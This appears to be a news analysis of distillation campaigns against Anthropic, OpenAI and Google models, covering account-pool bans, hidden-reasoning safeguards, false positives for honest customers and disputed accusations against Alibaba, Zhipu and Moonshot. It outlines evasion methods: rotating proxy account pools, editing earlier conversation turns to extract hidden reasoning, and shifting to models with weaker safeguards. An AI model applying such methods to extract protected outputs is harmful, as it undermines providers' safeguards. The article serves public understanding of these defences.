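Anthropic uses classifiers and account metadata to look for coordinated activity. It now tries to attribute a network of proxy accounts to an organisation and act against the whole network at once, instead of banning accounts one at a time. This seems only to have delayed Alibaba. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

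Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. A newer safeguard prevents new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the full reasoning. OpenAI has strengthened the separation of hidden reasoning between users and models, and checks streamed answers for leaks. In August, independent researchers described related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks, according to Tom's Hardware. This is a clearer success than the account bans, but only against the attacks the researchers knew about.

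Hiding a model's reasoning and withholding token probabilities both limit what a copyist can collect, regardless of how many accounts they use. The copyist can still train on the final answers, however, and honest customers lose the full reasoning that would help them check an answer.

### The cost to honest customers

Distillation is often legitimate. Google's smaller Gemini Flash models, for instance, are distilled from larger ones. Toner (2026) also said in written testimony to the US Senate that academics commonly distil commercial models for research, and that most people in the field accept this. A university group that sends 50,000 similar prompts may look much like a small company copying the model. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, says a particular challenge is that the same technique serves both legitimate and illegitimate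 purposes.

None of the disclosures by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI gives a false-positive rate. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of reasons. If 1% of those blocks were mistakes, they affected 114,000 legitimate accounts, but the true share could be much lower or higher.

Customers at least notice a ban. If a provider wrongly suspected the hospital, whose chatbot runs day and night on one account, and quietly sent its questions to a weaker model, the clinicians would get worse answers with no reason to distrust them. The agencies distinguish suspected from confirmed copying but accept silent changes in both cases.

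In March, according to Xataka, Anthropic began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones, proxies and internet domains linked to Chinese AI companies, without telling its customers. A researcher discovered the checks, and Anthropic removed them after criticism. Such checks would also flag a Chinese student abroad or an employee behind a company proxy.

### Did the measures reduce copying?

The providers have not published evidence that shows whether their defences work. They would need to compare the volume of copying before and after introducing a defence, or the quality of copies trained on protected and unprotected answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that its real-time defences "can degrade student model performance" but does not say by how much.

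Anthropic's totals rose after the first round of measures, from over 16 million exchanges across three developers in February to over 151 million from Alibaba alone between May and July. All three developers it had accused in February appeared again in September. The defences did not end the copying, but the increase does not prove that they failed, because better detection may explain part of it.

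The best evidence that safeguards have an effect concerns Zhipu, which tried to copy the cyber-security skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up after the safeguards weakened its results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to a rival US company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The safeguards protected one model, but the copying moved to others, which supports the agencies' call for providers to cooperate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun sharing information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum in April, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

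Just Security's article argues that technical defences cannot deter companies that face almost no penalty for copying, and recommends trade restrictions and sanctions. Uren doubts that these measures would work, because the grey market also serves students, programmers and hobbyists, and conversation logs are only a by-product of it.

### How much copying explains

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development of AI. That inference is weak because the number of requests measures how much effort a company put into copying but not how much its model gained. If the 151 million exchanges with Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens of answer, they came to about 151 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the text on which Google trained the small VaultGemma. Copying on that scale can't replace pretraining,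 but it could matter a great deal in the later stages, where developers use much less data to teach a model to reason and use tools. Anthropic reports that distillation gave significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

The advisory's chronology also cannot be right. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have copied Sonnet 4.5 for a later model.

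The sharpest dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that appeared on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop it. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Anthropic's September report does not settle the matter, because it mentions only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class and describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable.

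According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers. This could come from deliberate distillation, or from Claude answers that other people had posted online. If Moonshot was still forwarding requests to Claude in July, some of the answers may have come from Claude itself. A test on K3's downloadable weights would rule out forwarding but not the online posts.

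Moonshot denied in July that K3 was produced by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. By the end of September OpenAI had linked people associated with Moonshot to the campaign against its endpoint, though *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence. China's commerce ministry replied to the US agencies that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

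The accusers disagree about what the copies achieve. According to the Washington Examiner (2026), Kratsios wrote in a memorandum of 23 April that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals and only appear to match them, at a fraction of the cost.

The providers that report these campaigns compete with the companies they accuse, so they gain from being believed. Each provider also counts and attributes the traffic on its own systems. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as presenting the company as both victim and hero. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. If Chinese progress depends on copying, it does not show that the controls have failed.

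Critics also point out that the providers built their models on other people's work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The settlement makes the company less sympathetic, though it has no bearing on whether the 24,000 accounts existed. Qian, who wrote the grey-market profile, told ASIS International that beliefs about Chinese copying increasingly shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".
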